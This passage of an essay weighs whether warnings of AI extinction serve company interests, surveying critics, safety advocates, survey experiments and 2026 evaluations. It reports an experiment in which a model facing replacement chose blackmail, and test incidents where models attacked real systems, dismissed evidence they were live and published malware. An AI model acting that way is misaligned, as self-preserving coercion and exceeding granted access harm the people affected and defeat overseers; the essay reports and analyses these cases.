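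The fullest restatement came from Blast, an independent, donation-funded news site. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* ("AI: who profits from fear of the end of the world?"), published on 22 October, Benoit (2026) argues that a deliberately vague "existential risk" attracts investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules, and makes people forget the energy that AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. Prévost's publisher had printed the first of these claims on the book's back cover two years earlier. "Vague" fits the warnings of 2023 better than those of September 2026, when Hubinger gave a probability and Coxon gave a date. It is still a fair description of the mechanism, since neither man explained how the killing would happen in the remarks AFP quoted.

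Benoit also groups engineers who resign, bosses who ask for safeguards and billionaires who quote the Book of Revelation in a single sentence, much as Prévost had grouped all his prophets together. Coxon doesn't fit easily in that group. He wanted governments to intervene, or the companies to slow down together, because he thought no company could build such an AI responsibly by itself. A trade unionist who reads NVO could support that demand without believing any of the claims about extinction.

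## Replies from the AI safety side and the evidence on the disputed points

The AI safety side has mostly answered the charge that its warnings are marketing without mentioning Prévost or his book. One of the fullest replies in French came from Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning researcher who became president of Pause AI in December 2025. The group campaigns for an international halt to the race towards AI that equals or surpasses people in every kind of intelligence. In *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of the Belgian economics quarterly Gresea Échos, the interviewer put to him the critics' argument that the extinction story makes AI look inevitable and its makers look like responsible guardians.

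Fournes replied that independent researchers, notably Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had developed the idea before OpenAI and Anthropic took it up. He did not defend the companies, and said OpenAI used to change its message to suit its audience. He added that both firms had largely stopped talking about extinction about eighteen months earlier because it was bad publicity. It would be odd for them to stop if such talk helped sales, but Amodei's support for a slowdown in July 2026 has since made his remark out of date.

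The same issue has an interview with Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, who agrees with Bengio and Hinton that people could lose control of AI. He also says the big technology companies oppose all regulation and exploit the alarm of famous scientists.

### The case for fearing AI

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case in five steps. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from the safety side.

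1. It is hard to tell a machine exactly what people want. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running and to acquire resources, since it cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off.
3. An AI that can improve itself might do so again and again, each time more effectively, until it far surpassed human intelligence.
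4. When people noticed that it was pursuing the wrong goal, it would resist correction, because a corrected machine would no longer pursue that goal.
5. A machine much better than people at planning and persuasion would win the struggle.

A machine would not need to hate people to harm them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, imagines one that chills the planet because it computes better in the cold. *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026) published his remarks in French with a commentary. Yampolskiy concedes that his scenarios are guesses and compares people to squirrels, which cannot imagine a gun or a trap. This is candid, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because refuting one scenario does not refute the forecast.

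Engineers have found some behaviour that resembles the second step. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it learned that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. The model chose blackmail in 96 percent of the tests. Storchan notes that Anthropic had deliberately left the model few ethical options and that nobody had seen such blackmail in ordinary use.

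Fournes says that safety researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 30 percent on average, and he calls their field's conclusions unanimous. The French campaign Pause IA lists such estimates in its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, which includes an average from 44 safety researchers in 2021. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take a job trying to prevent one, so a high average among them is unsurprising. In an older survey of machine learning researchers in general, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reached human level.

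Fournes argues that even a 3 percent chance of disaster would justify an unprecedented effort. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, defends the underlying principle: the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle works well for asteroids, because astronomers can count them, but its weakness is that anyone can invent a disaster and assign it a 3 percent probability.

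Prévost could borrow a technical objection to the five-step case from other critics. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would want to preserve them. They argued that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to stop before building one. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence might manipulate people into giving it what it needed, so the safest time to stop is before anyone builds it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, has given the same advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one." Yampolskiy, an alarmist, agrees, but he and Pinker disagree about whether companies will take the advice if nobody forces them.

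### Warnings older than the companies

Some early warnings about losing control of machines came from people who had no AI products to sell. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, described in 1965 how a machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

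Prévost could accept all this and still ask why an idea from the 1950s became front-page news in 2023. Companies could benefit from the fear without having invented it, and they could give it publicity that Good, a statistician writing in 1965, could not. The intelligence explosion Good described is also the event that singularitarians look forward to, so the hope and the fear come from the same idea, as one would expect from Prévost's account. The age of a belief is also not evidence that it is true.

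Many people who now warn about AI catastrophe could earn more by keeping quiet. According to Fournes, some safety researchers at nonprofits have given up salaries of several million euros at commercial laboratories. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though they still have some stake in the warnings, since a nonprofit that works on AI catastrophe needs donors who take that risk seriously.

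A belief can be true even if someone benefits from spreading it. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglars, but burglars exist. The locksmith's interest affects only how much weight his word deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and an executive would issue a warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so her estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than drop to zero. Now suppose a researcher resigns in protest, which he would do 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. His resignation is three times as likely if the danger is real, so her estimate should rise to 25 percent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

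Suspicion is still reasonable when the person making a claim also controls the evidence for it. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that her editors almost always ask whether a claim about what AI can do is "just marketing". She suggests asking companies, academics, independent experts and both American parties, and suspecting hype less when many of them agree. She thinks AI's dangers in hacking and biology pass that test, but she did not list extinction among them.

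### What the companies gain from fear

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Licensing could make the public safer and also keep out competitors who cannot afford the legal costs. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's draft AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In November 2026 the company proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become. The proposal does not constrain OpenAI until someone adopts it, and the company's response to earlier rules is a reason to wait and see what it does if a legislature writes the limits.

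This record supports a narrower version of Prévost's argument, in which executives use fear to gain a say in policy and then resist the rules that would bind them. It gives less support to the idea that fear is good for business. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, and that a company which frightens legislators is likely to face more regulation. Executives' warnings can also be used against the companies in court. In a November 2026 lawsuit, the plaintiffs cited them when asking for a halt to the development of the most advanced models.

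Prévost's best answer is that danger may attract investors to AI, whereas it never attracted them to cigarettes. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the American financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company would not need such contracts to spread fear, but it might need them to be the only one describing the danger, which fits Prévost's suspicion quite well.

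Safety campaigners and accelerationists also oppose each other over legislation. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, while Andreessen's investment firm fought it. The governor vetoed the bill, saying it might burden the state's AI companies. Sun told Qureshi that accelerationists have made "doomer" almost a slur against anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI, and that it works as an insult in Washington. She thinks the label also keeps young engineers out of safety work.

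Prévost could reply that rival churches also fight bitterly over doctrine they mostly share, and that warehouse workers had no more say in this quarrel than in any other. That complaint about who takes part is fair, but the outcome still matters, because a company that needs a permit to train a model has less power than one that does not. Fournes wants governments to require such permits above a certain amount of computing power, along with independent safety tests. He also warns that if engineers learned to control a very powerful AI, its owner would hold unprecedented power. Prévost's readers would object to little in that warning except its assumption that someone could build such an AI.

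### Whether extinction talk distracts people from present harms

Critics often say that fear of a future catastrophe makes people forget the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

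Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious each would be.

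People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18. In the third study, participants in every group rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi therefore call their findings on immediate harms mixed and report no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of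 long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, went further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Prévost can answer that reading five headlines once may not have the same effect as reading such headlines for three years, and that participants gave their answers soon after reading them. Participants could also rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim. But it also says that they leave open who sets the agenda of institutions, who gets funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators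 attend to. Such a survey cannot measure, for example, the choice of sources in the AFP dispatch of September 2026, which quoted only experts from AI laboratories.

There is some evidence about politicians, but only from particular cases. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed several bills on deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In both cases, politicians who had heard much about extinction still acted on present harms. It is impossible to say whether they would have done more without the warnings about extinction.

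Warning of extinction may not be a good way to frighten people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want strict rules for AI companies therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms Prévost cares about.

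### What the events of 2026 say about the danger

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into another company's systems during testing, Anthropic checked its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. All four happened during exercises in which the company had asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they attacked real systems.

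Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had accepted those statements too quickly. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that it was on a real system, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode from the same point. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that 15 outside computers installed. In a simulation of that exercise, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

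The incidents show that a current AI system can do real damage its makers did not intend, and that tests before release can miss the problem. Mythos 5 even searched for money to pay for a phone number it needed, a small example of a machine seeking resources to finish a task. But the damage resulted from a badly configured test, and Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had removed their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the models had no goals beyond the exercise, did not cooperate with each other and did not try to hide what they had done. Extinction would require an AI that could keep itself running against determined human opposition, an ability these models did not need to cause the damage they did.

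Prévost's best answer is that people made the mistakes. A company and its contractor left a connection open and ran powerful software without its protections, and a court would call that negligence if a chemical plant did it. Anthropic agrees that isolating the tests would probably have prevented the incidents, but adds that the models should behave properly even when other protections fail. Both the human precautions and the models' behaviour need attention. Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which chose the evidence, though it has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently.

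METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up its own development, which matters to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, so a year's progress at the old pace would take between just over four and about eleven months. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes other laboratories' models.

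If the pace of AI progress stays doubled, AI will reach in five years what it would otherwise have reached in ten, but an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one come faster still. One measurement cannot establish that, although METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The pace of progress also does not show whether a more capable system would turn against people. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

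These findings make it harder to defend the claim that no future AI system could end the world, but the claim remains plausible for present systems. Prévost could also cite Anthropic's decision to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it still means that a private company decides how much voters may learn about a technology that some of its own staff think could kill them.
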